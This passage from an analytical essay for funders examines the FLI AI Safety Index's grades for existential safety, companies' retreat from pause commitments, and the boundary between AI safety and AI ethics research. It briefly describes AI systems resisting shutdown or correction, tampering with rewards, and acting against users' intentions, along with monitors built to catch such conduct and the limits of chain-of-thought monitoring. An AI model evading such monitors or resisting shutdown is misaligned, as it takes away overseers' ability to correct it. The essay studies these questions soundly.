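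Ana would fund the proposal as it stands. Ben would fund a version designed for outside inspectors, who could use the monitor to argue for delaying a release. Ben admits that companies could still use the published method, but inspectors would have it too. The inspectors would also need access to the internals of the companies' models, so he would make the second year's funding conditional on a written promise of access from at least one company.

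## Grading companies on existential safety

Funders, journalists and officials also have to judge the companies that build advanced AI, but few have time to read every company's safety documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known attempt to assess the companies for them. Twice a year, a panel of outside experts grades companies from A+ to F. The institute hopes that visible, comparable grades will put reputational pressure on companies to do better.

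The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses evidence available up to 3 June 2026. Seven reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, which the institute groups into six domains. Existential safety is one of these domains and has four indicators.

### From evidence to a letter

"Existential safety strategy" covers a company's published plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. The institute looks for a credible way to solve the alignment and control problems, and for clear criteria for halting development. It also wants companies to explain how society would govern such systems, including how to stop insiders from using them to seize political power.

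"Internal monitoring and control interventions" covers how a company monitors the AI systems its own staff use, often before release. Research on monitoring earns credit only if the company also explains whether and how it will use the results. "Technical AI safety research" lists publications relevant to extreme risks. "Supporting external safety research" covers mentoring, grants and special access to models for outsiders.

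The institute's staff collect the evidence in grading sheets, and each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in the domains they know about. For existential safety, an A requires a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards, a C requires a basic strategy, and an F means the company has no credible strategy. Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters.

The institute then turns the letters into numbers. An A is worth 4, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus changes the number by 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains with equal weight. It rounds down when it converts the averages back to letters for publication. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the last two editions, so its grade fell from a C+ to a C.

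| Company | Existential safety, Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Overall, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D | D | D+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | F | D | D+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D- | D | D | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | F | F | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | F | F | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | F | F | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | F | F | F | F (0.65) |
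| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F | F (0.33) |

The institute wrote in its 2026 findings that no company exceeds C- on existential safety. This is true but misleading, because the highest existential safety grade on its scorecard is D+. The findings also list OpenAI's overall grade as C+, but the scorecard lists it as C, which matches the company's score.

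The overall grade is a poor guide to existential safety. If Anthropic had scored zero in that domain, its overall score would have dropped to about 2.4, still a C+.

The small improvements since 2025 are hard to interpret because the panel also changed. Six people graded the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and eight graded the winter edition. Two of those eight then left and one new reviewer joined. Not everyone grades every domain, and the winter edition required only three grades for each. If one of three graders moves from a D to a C, the average rises by a third of a point, which is enough to turn a D into a D+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies improved or the panel became slightly more generous.

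### OpenAI's grading sheet

OpenAI has risen furthest in this domain, from F to D+ in a year. In its 2026 assessment of OpenAI, the institute found no explicit strategy for keeping AGI aligned or under control, and no quantitative plan. It did find principles, such as relying on several layers of defence, and a conditional promise to halt work on the most dangerous models.

The evidence on monitoring is better. OpenAI says that one of its most capable reasoning models monitors all its standard internal coding agents. The model sees each agent's whole conversation, including its written reasoning and use of software tools, and alerts the company if the agent seems to be acting against its user's intentions or breaking security rules.

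The institute also lists 28 OpenAI publications on extreme risks since 2023, five of them from the first five months of 2026. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund for outside researchers created by Britain's AI Security Institute, and it offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits to use its models. It gives deeper access only to trusted assessors.

OpenAI probably received a slightly higher grade than Google DeepMind because it has a working monitor, though the reviewers' published comments do not confirm this. Google DeepMind has more publications (40) and a research fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. But on monitoring, it promises only to add safeguards if a risk assessment finds that internal use would otherwise be unacceptably risky.

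A reviewer's choice of weights can affect a grade as much as the evidence does. Suppose two reviewers agree that OpenAI deserves 0 for strategy, 2 for monitoring, 3 for research and 2 for supporting outsiders. One weights the four equally, gets 1.75 and gives a C-. The other thinks the rest matters little without a strategy, so she gives strategy 70 per cent of the weight and the others 10 per cent each, which produces 0.7, a D-. The average of their grades is a D, which neither reviewer would have given.

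### Why the grades are so low

The reviewers found that even the top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had "no explicit safety strategy". On a strict reading of the grading scale, that should mean an F. They did better only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The D+ is therefore more a reward for that work than a judgement that they have a weak plan.

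Several reviewers said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that this risked an irreversible loss of control. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing that risk sensible but entirely inadequate.

Reviewers also doubted the main technical approaches. One objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". Amodei's stated aim for 2027 is tools that reliably detect most problems in a model, and the reviewer replied that such tools would still miss some. The same reviewer thought interpretability draws attention to the inside of the model and away from the circumstances in which people use it. Another criticism was that chain-of-thought monitoring relies on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which may not reflect how it reached the answer.

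One reviewer also rejected alignment as a company's main safety strategy. The reviewer argued that the worst harms so far include chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide and AI systems that help with cyberattacks, and that alignment is arguably "working 'too well'" in these cases, because the system flatters or obeys its user. This supports Critch's view that obedience to each user is not enough to ensure safety. Cyberattacks are the better example, because Christiano would probably call a chatbot that flatters a suicidal person misaligned, since few people would want that on reflection.

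Detecting a danger can help prevent it if the company has promised to stop when it finds something alarming, so it is especially important whether companies keep those promises.

### The retreat from promises to pause

Four companies have weakened or dropped commitments to stop on their own if their models approached a danger threshold.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Policy in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
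| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever safety measures fall behind the models (2023) | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | Release only models whose remaining risk is "medium" or lower | Halt work on a model at the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards, but perhaps relax requirements if a rival releases a risky system without similar ones |
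| Google DeepMind | Put development or deployment on hold | No commitment to a hold |
| Meta | Stop development at the "Critical" level | Develop with mitigations |

The first version of Google DeepMind's safety framework said the company "would" put work on hold, the second said its response "may" include doing so, and the third dropped the commitment. OpenAI adopted its present policy in April 2025. By July, the summary of the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) already cited abandoned voluntary commitments as a reason for legally binding oversight.

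Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so strict measures by one company could be counterproductive. This argument has some merit, because if the most careful company stops and the others carry on, the most careless ones may end up in the lead. But if every company will stop only if the others do, each can use the others as a reason to continue, so nobody stops. One reviewer concluded that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

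The companies have become more willing to discuss a joint pause. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want it to be possible to slow or halt work on the most advanced models, and the head of Google DeepMind says he would back a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three positions are conditional on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and none specified what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Anthropic announced its pretraining delay in November 2026, four months after the institute published these grades.

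Between the winter and summer editions, Anthropic rose from D to D+ on existential safety and from C+ to B- on safety frameworks, even though its promise to stop had become much weaker. The second rise may be tiny, since its winter score was 2.65 and a B- starts at 2.7. Reviewers also praised the detail of its new framework and its provisions for outside review. Still, a reader who saw only the letter grades would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become slightly stronger.

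### Safety that outsiders can see

The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, for example, so the index cannot grade that spending. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful because it cannot verify them, which it calls a significant limitation. It accepts that it may undervalue safety culture, that the panel cannot cover every kind of expertise, and that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements.

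Z.ai told the institute that it has an internal strategy for existential risk but has not published it. It also reported that it logs all internal use of its models, keeps the records for at least 30 days and monitors suspicious outputs as they appear. As reported, these measures are firmer than Google DeepMind's conditional promise, but Z.ai still got an F, and its sheet lists no public monitoring plan.

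Rewarding disclosure is partly justified, because outsiders cannot rely on a plan that nobody outside the company has seen, and assurance requires good grounds for trust as well as good behaviour. But an F can mean either that the institute found a company's practices dangerous or that it found very little to assess. Anyone using the index to decide which company to work with, or which to regulate first, needs to read the sheet to learn what the F means.

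Counting publications has a similar weakness, because it gives a minor paper the same weight as a breakthrough and ignores work a company keeps private. Reviewers evidently consider more than the count, because on that measure alone Google DeepMind would not have scored below OpenAI.

Companies have mostly responded in general terms. After the winter edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told reporters that the company would keep innovating on safety "at pace with capabilities". xAI replied "Legacy media lies", which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) took to be an automated response. The American Bazaar quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company shares its safety frameworks and evaluations to help raise industry standards.

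Mistral made a more substantial objection in 2026. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify. Mistral argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. But customers' controls do little to stop a customer who wants to do harm. The index also gives open models some credit, since the sheet counts them as deep access for outside researchers. Mistral did not explain in its answer why it has published no strategy for existential risk, no monitoring plan and none of the safety research that the institute counts.

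### Who chose the questions

The Future of Life Institute wants governments to regulate advanced AI much more strictly. Its president, Max Tegmark, said he would like an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, so that companies would have to prove to it that their models are safe before selling them (Kulp, 2025, *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*). The institute also promotes existential safety as a field, picks the indicators and selects the panel. One reviewer is Krueger, who helped to introduce the term "existential safety" in 2020. Axios pointed out that he and other prominent panel members share serious concerns about advanced AI.

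One of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, moving from zero to full marks on this indicator would add 0.07 to a company's overall score, which would have been enough to restore OpenAI's C+.

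The choice of standard for an A matters more. Stuart Russell, who is also on the panel, has said he wants proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. The institute found no public quantitative plan at any of the nine companies. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to produce a trustworthy one, in which case no company can currently earn an A, however hard it tries. In the winter edition, the institute responded that companies should either present a credible plan or make clear that they do not intend to build such systems. That is a reasonable demand, but it does little to help people compare the companies' efforts.

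A more optimistic panel might have given the same evidence a C, but it could hardly have disputed that the quantitative plans are missing. The sheets are public, so a sceptical funder could pay a few reviewers with different views to grade them again and see how much the result depends on the choice of panel.

Tegmark says the institute's survey of companies is already affecting their internal discussions, and cites as evidence that more than half now answer it. Five of nine answered in 2026, compared with five of eight in the previous edition. Meta joined the respondents and xAI dropped out. The response rate is weak evidence of growing influence, although companies may take the grades seriously without admitting it.

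### One subject or two

The index separates governance from existential safety, in a domain called "Governance and accountability" that covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. But the strategy indicator under existential safety also covers how a company would govern AGI, prevent extreme concentrations of power and share the benefits if AI replaced most workers. Promises to pause appear under both existential safety and safety frameworks. After the summer 2025 edition, the index moved companies' positions on AI legislation from governance to information sharing.

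Some separation is sensible because it keeps the same evidence from counting several times. But the division leaves important work without a clear place. The strategy indicator excludes documents that mainly recommend action by others, such as governments, so a company's detailed proposal for a treaty would get no credit there. Yet reviewers praised OpenAI's call for global governance institutions when they discussed existential safety. The institute's definition of existential safety research also favours technical work.

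The index treats alignment and governance as one subject when it describes a good strategy, but grades them separately on the scorecard. This affects how the leading companies compare. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a D+ for existential safety, but averaging the published letter grades for existential safety, safety frameworks and governance gives Anthropic about 2.3, OpenAI 1.9 and Google DeepMind 1.6. These averages are rough because the letter grades are rounded down.

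The wider average fits a definition of existential safety that includes governance. A board that can overrule the chief executive, or an employee who can safely report a hidden danger, might stop a catastrophe that the company's technical staff failed to prevent. The narrower grade, without the parts of the strategy indicator about sharing wealth and power, is better suited to someone who wants to know only whether a company can control its systems.

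## Drawing the line with AI ethics and everyday AI safety

One reviewer cited chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide as evidence against the companies' safety plans. These chatbots do not threaten humanity's survival, so anyone organising an existential safety programme has to decide whether work on such present harms belongs inside the programme, alongside it or outside it. Researchers in AI ethics do much of this work, on subjects such as bias, privacy and who is accountable for an algorithm's decisions. Others work on everyday AI safety, which includes keeping robots from hitting pedestrians.

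### The same three projects under three definitions

Suppose a funder receives three applications. One team wants to audit hiring software for racial bias. Another wants to make delivery robots stop reliably in snow, which the robots rarely encountered in training. A third wants to check an AI agent's internal activity for signs that it plans to avoid being switched off.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count all three as AI safety. Their "Safety Conception" of the field includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI. This still leaves out part of AI ethics. For example, whether a government has the right to let an algorithm decide who gets a benefit is a question of legitimacy, and the answer could be no even if the algorithm harmed nobody. Work on justice for an algorithm's victims, or on new forms of political representation, also falls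 mostly outside AI safety under this definition.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from safety engineers' usual, much narrower definition, under which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. By this definition, only the robot project is plainly about safety. They argue that in AI the word "safety" has undergone "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of what words about harm mean. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker one. It spread horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour such as adults shunning a colleague, and vertically, to milder behaviour such as a single unkind act. "Safety" has spread horizontally to systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to people's emotional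 wellbeing.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the word "safety" has been stretched too far, but they quote two people who think it has. John Tasioulas, who directed an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, said that the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the American agency that protects workers from injury to prevent discrimination as well.

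Existential risk is an odd item on the list of additions, because extinction looks more like an extreme case of the harm to human health that safety engineers have always tried to prevent. The concern about outcomes that need not injure anybody, such as a permanent loss of control over how society is run, is newer. Engineers also could not learn from an extinction afterwards, as they are used to doing with accidents.

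Critch treats existential safety as a special case of AI safety and scores research areas by how much they would help with it. His scores put the three projects in an unexpected order.

| Project | Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Engineers' traditional definition | Critch's score for the research area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit hiring software for bias | Inside | At most on the edge | 6 out of 10 (fairness) |
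| Make delivery robots stop in snow | Inside | Inside | 1 out of 10 (robustness) |
| Detect plans to avoid being switched off | Inside | A recent addition | 8 out of 10 (interpretability) |

Critch would expect the least benefit from the only project that a traditional safety engineer would certainly accept. An organiser who assumes that accidents have more to do with extinction than bias does should at least consider his reasons.

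Critch argued in the comments on his post, in reply to Christiano, that an AI system has to fit into society as well as serve its user, so it must be transparent and visibly fair. Otherwise, he said, people will fight over what the system is doing and whom it favours, and he expects this political instability to increase existential risk. He also praised the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, because it began giving governments a say in what companies may design their systems to work out about people. Daniel Filan objected that the European Union is not the same as the people of Europe, and that the details of a rule matter more than the precedent.

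By Critch's reasoning, the hiring audit helps existential safety most if it gives outsiders inspection powers they could later use on more dangerous systems. An audit that a company runs privately to avoid lawsuits would help little.

### Whether one panel should judge everything

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against setting up a separate discipline for existential risk under any name, so their argument applies to existential safety as much as to a narrow use of "AI safety". They point out that small and large harms often have the same cause. For example, a language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. Most technical safety research also uses present-day models and would look much the same whatever harm the researchers had in mind.

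A narrow field can therefore select people by their beliefs. Two teams might run similar experiments on today's models, but only the team that connects its results to future systems would get credit for safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping and think it makes the field less effective because people with wider knowledge of society might also have useful ideas about catastrophes. They add that companies can talk about distant dangers while resisting effective rules for the products they already sell.

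Their central argument is that a field will prevent more harm if it ranks projects purely by how much harm they would prevent than if it considers only catastrophes. This is hard to dispute as long as somebody can do the ranking. Suppose the robot project would save three lives. If the project on AI agents lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million, it would save 82 expected lives, counting only people alive today. If it lowered the chance by one in 10 billion, it would save less than one. Nobody can measure which figure is closer to the truth. The hiring audit would save no lives, so the panel would also have to decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as a death.

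Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply to people who fear that work on catastrophic risks would lose out. They say this work would lose only its automatic priority and would still be funded if it prevented more harm, but they suspect that it would not. A single panel that shared their suspicion would turn down the project on AI agents, and a panel with the opposite view might turn down the audit. When nobody can check the estimates, separate budgets protect each kind of work against one panel's mistake. Even someone who accepts the Safety Conception as a definition of the field therefore has a good reason to keep a fund for existential safety.

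Their practical advice does not depend on merging the budgets. They want researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms to publish in the same places, and they want AI companies to stop running separate ethics and safety teams. People who study toxic language in chatbots should follow research on how models work internally, and people who study deception by AI should learn from work on misinformation. They also ask safety funders to consider research that is not presented as a way to prevent catastrophe. An existential safety fund can follow this advice and still ask each applicant how the results would help prevent a catastrophe.

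### What peer-reviewed safety research is about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tried to establish what AI safety researchers work on. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases of academic papers for work on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by tracing work related to 11 influential papers. They removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

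The review sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that makes mistakes when some of its training examples have the wrong labels. The second largest dealt with poor monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing why a model made a decision. The third covered systems whose purpose had been misunderstood or badly specified by their makers, and the fourth covered agents whose goals differ from people's preferences. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included work on agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, as well as the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

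Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural continuation of older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and power stations. They warn that presenting it as mainly about existential risk may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, cause the public to misunderstand the field, and lead people who doubt the predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general. They do not want researchers to stop studying existential risk. Kasirzadeh's accumulative route to catastrophe is a subject the two groups have in common.

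The search terms probably affected the ranking. A search for "robust" will find many papers about noise, because statisticians use the word for methods that tolerate it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out most preprints and all online forums, where people concerned about extinction publish much of their work. The field has also grown a great deal since 2023. The review is good evidence that AI safety research isn't all about extinction, but it can't show what share of the whole field is about extinction.

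A count of topics also can't show why people did the research. In the review, a well-known paper on RLHF, a method of training chatbots with human feedback, counts as work on control, but it could belong to existential safety, everyday safety or product development, depending on whose purpose one considers. The three drawbacks are plausible, but testing them would require asking researchers whether the extinction framing had put them off.

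### How often safety and ethics researchers work together

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* studies people instead of topics. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove papers that were not really about either subject. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

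Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with just one paper. They report that 83.1 per cent of the co-authorship links joined two people in the same group. With two groups of similar size, random pairing would give about 50 per cent.

Part of the separation between safety and ethics researchers comes from Roytburg and Miller's method. They classify people by the keywords in their papers, and use the same papers to link them. If two people write a paper about tricking chatbots into breaking their rules, it counts towards classifying both as safety researchers and also links them to each other. If the method is applied strictly, an author with only safety papers and an author with only ethics papers can never have written a paper together, because it would have changed at least one of their labels.

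The 83.1 per cent figure also takes little account of people who do both. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller give separate figures of 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. These are consistent with the overall figure only if the calculation has just two groups, so it must either omit the mixed authors or assign each of them to one group.

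Roytburg and Miller also found that a few well-connected people link the two communities. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the ordinary shape of research networks, in which a few people have many co-authors.

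| Pair of authors | Share connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| One safety and one ethics researcher | 16.9% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |

If the labels had been shuffled, 21.5 per cent of the mixed pairs would have been connected, so the gap between the communities is real. But ethics researchers are slightly easier to reach from the safety side than from elsewhere in ethics. This suggests that AI ethics is a collection of scattered groups, and a funder who wants to work with "the ethics community" may have to approach several of them.

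The boundary set by the keyword lists is not the one an existential safety funder cares about. "Existential risk" is on the safety list, but so are "testing" and "validation", which apply to any software. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list, so a paper about regulating AI to prevent extinction would look like a bridge between the fields. Counting co-authors also misses people who use each other's work without writing together. Roytburg and Miller chose not to study citations, which are noisy but would have captured some of that influence.

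### The charge that extinction distracts from present harms

The two communities also compete for attention. The strongest form of the distraction charge is that ministers, journalists and donors can deal with only so many problems at once, and extinction warnings crowd out present harms even if nobody is lying about extinction. Warnings from famous scientists make better headlines than a biased loan decision, and they make the companies that build advanced AI seem like the natural people to consult. Those companies have reason to prefer rules for future systems to costly rules for the products they sell now. Present systems often harm people with little money or political influence, so their problems are put off.

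A 2023 editorial in *Nature* emphasised this argument, as did the philosopher David Thorstad and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that wealthy countries have defined the danger, and points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models. A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, although it accepted that they could not rule out a catastrophe.

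In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the charge into testable claims. These are that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues argue that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also note that academics and civil society groups signed the best-known statement on extinction risk alongside the executives.

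Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer. The point about investment is still convincing. The point about signatures is weaker, because a long list of names does not show who has access to ministers.

### What the survey experiments measured

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction make ordinary people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

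In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be.

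As intended, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. The next table gives their effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The adjusted P value in brackets shows how surprising the result would be if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

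| Rating of immediate harms | First test | June test |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

One result does fit the distraction charge. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in June, when the figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May. However, the June sample included no Britons, so it did not repeat the British half of the May test.

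In the June study, all groups also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, and they are right about this kind of distraction. The June study was their own replication, and no independent researchers seem to have published another.

The experiments recorded opinions immediately after people had read a few headlines, so they cannot show the effects of years of news coverage. Participants also rated each risk separately and could give both extinction and bias high scores, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose which stories go on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, but their published test of distraction relies on the separate ratings.

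### Public concern, money and legislative time

Some readers claimed more than the result supports. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concluded that the charge "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

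Even in politics, more attention to one subject need not mean less for another. A parliamentary committee might hold ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If warnings of extinction persuade it to hold twenty, with six on extinction, present harms get fourteen. If it still holds ten, with six on extinction, present harms get only four. To find out which happens, researchers would have to compare hearings, officials' time and new laws before and after the surge of warnings in 2023, and between countries where extinction received more and less attention.

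Fearnley and Habli report that the discussion paper for the British summit that year listed bias and disruption to jobs along with misuse and loss of control. This is a small piece of evidence that present harms were still on the agenda, though it doesn't show how much of the ministers' time they received.

Money raises the same problem. Funding for preventing AI catastrophes has grown quickly, but this took money from AI ethics only if the donors would otherwise have given it there. Many might have given to malaria prevention or pandemic preparedness instead. A direct trade-off is more likely at a government research agency with a fixed AI budget, where each grant for one subject leaves less for the other. A funder who wants to avoid contributing to the problem can check where its own money came from, which is easier than settling the question for the whole field.

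### A broad coalition or a sharp purpose

The forum essay *We are fighting a shared battle* argues for a broad political coalition, on the grounds that the same actors are responsible for existential and other harms and that similar measures would restrain them. Outside audits and whistleblower protection are good examples of such measures, since an employee might reveal either a biased product or a dangerous one.

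Expert opinion does not divide neatly into two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most over the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent. The top two risks matter both to people who fear extinction and to people who study present abuses of power.

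A coalition could also help existential safety advocates reach the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They say concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Most of them work for campaign and policy organisations, so they know the subject but have a professional interest in better messages. Their argument fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider immediate harms more likely.

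People working on existential safety, AI ethics and everyday AI safety will not always want the same laws. If a company lets anyone download its model, outsiders can check it for bias, but criminals can remove its safeguards. A limit on training more powerful systems would not help someone whom existing software has unfairly rejected for a job. A coalition can survive such disagreements if its members campaign together on particular measures and do not pretend to share a single goal.

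Research grants need a more precise purpose, because reviewers have to reject most applications and need a reason. An existential safety fund usually does best to keep work on present harms alongside its programme. It would pay for the whole project on AI agents. It could share the cost of the hiring audit with an ethics funder, paying for the part that develops inspection methods for more capable systems. It would leave work on the delivery robots to the companies that sell them, unless the team had a serious plan for applying its method to systems that could cause a catastrophe. Joint projects could also include some that Roytburg and Miller suggest, such as using interpretability tools to find the source of a model's bias, or creating a test that a model passes only if it both resists misuse and treats different groups fairly.

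A programme has become too broad if its staff cannot name a worthwhile project they rejected as outside their remit. It is also a bad sign if the share of money going to existential risks falls year after year without anyone having decided that it should, or if companies present ordinary product improvements as safety work and nobody objects. Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word "safety" stops being useful in practice, and they ask people to be explicit about what they mean by it.

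When a funding programme is too narrow, the applications show it. Researchers add a paragraph about extinction to work they would have done anyway, and the people who know most about how AI already harms the public stop applying or never get invited to advise. A funder can check for this by removing statements of belief about extinction from a sample of old proposals, leaving the methods and the plans for using the results, and asking new reviewers to score them. If the edited versions score much lower than the originals did, the programme has been rewarding applicants for sharing the funder's worries.

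## Choosing between existential safety and other ways of organising the field

Even a funder who draws all these boundaries sensibly may have chosen the wrong way to organise the field. At least four alternatives have serious supporters. The British government chose "AI security" in 2025. The International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts write with the backing of some 30 governments, covers a broad range of risks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue for making society more resilient to AI's harms in general. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) say people should prepare for a rush of new problems, many of which would remain even if AI systems were aligned and humanity's survival were certain.

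### AI security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* put national security and crime first, and announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks he meant. Supporters of the new name can argue that protecting citizens from attack is a government's basic job, and that police forces and allied governments already know how to work together on it.

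The heading therefore includes ordinary crime, which existential safety leaves out, but drops some of what people had called AI safety. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the government as saying that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Krueger, a former research director of the institute, gives a political reason for such changes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. He says the Trump administration and technology interests had tied "AI safety" to "wokeness", which made it easier to dismiss worries about both unemployment and extinction, and that this led to some rebranding as "AI security". He doesn't say whether this political pressure explains the British decision.

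The institute's work seems to have changed less than its name. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Kyle said the work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. Both men had reason to play down the change. But in a statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government also warned that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, and its short mission statement refers to the risks of advanced AI without mentioning crime or national security.

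The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objects to the UK institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It argues that advanced AI models have security weaknesses that make them risky to use in defence. A security institute may find it hard to acknowledge these risks if its partners want to use the models.

Security also works best as a heading for risks that involve an attacker. Gradual disempowerment doesn't involve one, because each company that replaces its staff with AI is acting lawfully. And an institute inside the Cabinet Office is badly placed to study how a government might use AI to stay in power permanently.

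### The International AI Safety Report's list

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report sorts eight risks into three groups. Malicious use covers scams and other criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover lost jobs and damage to people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

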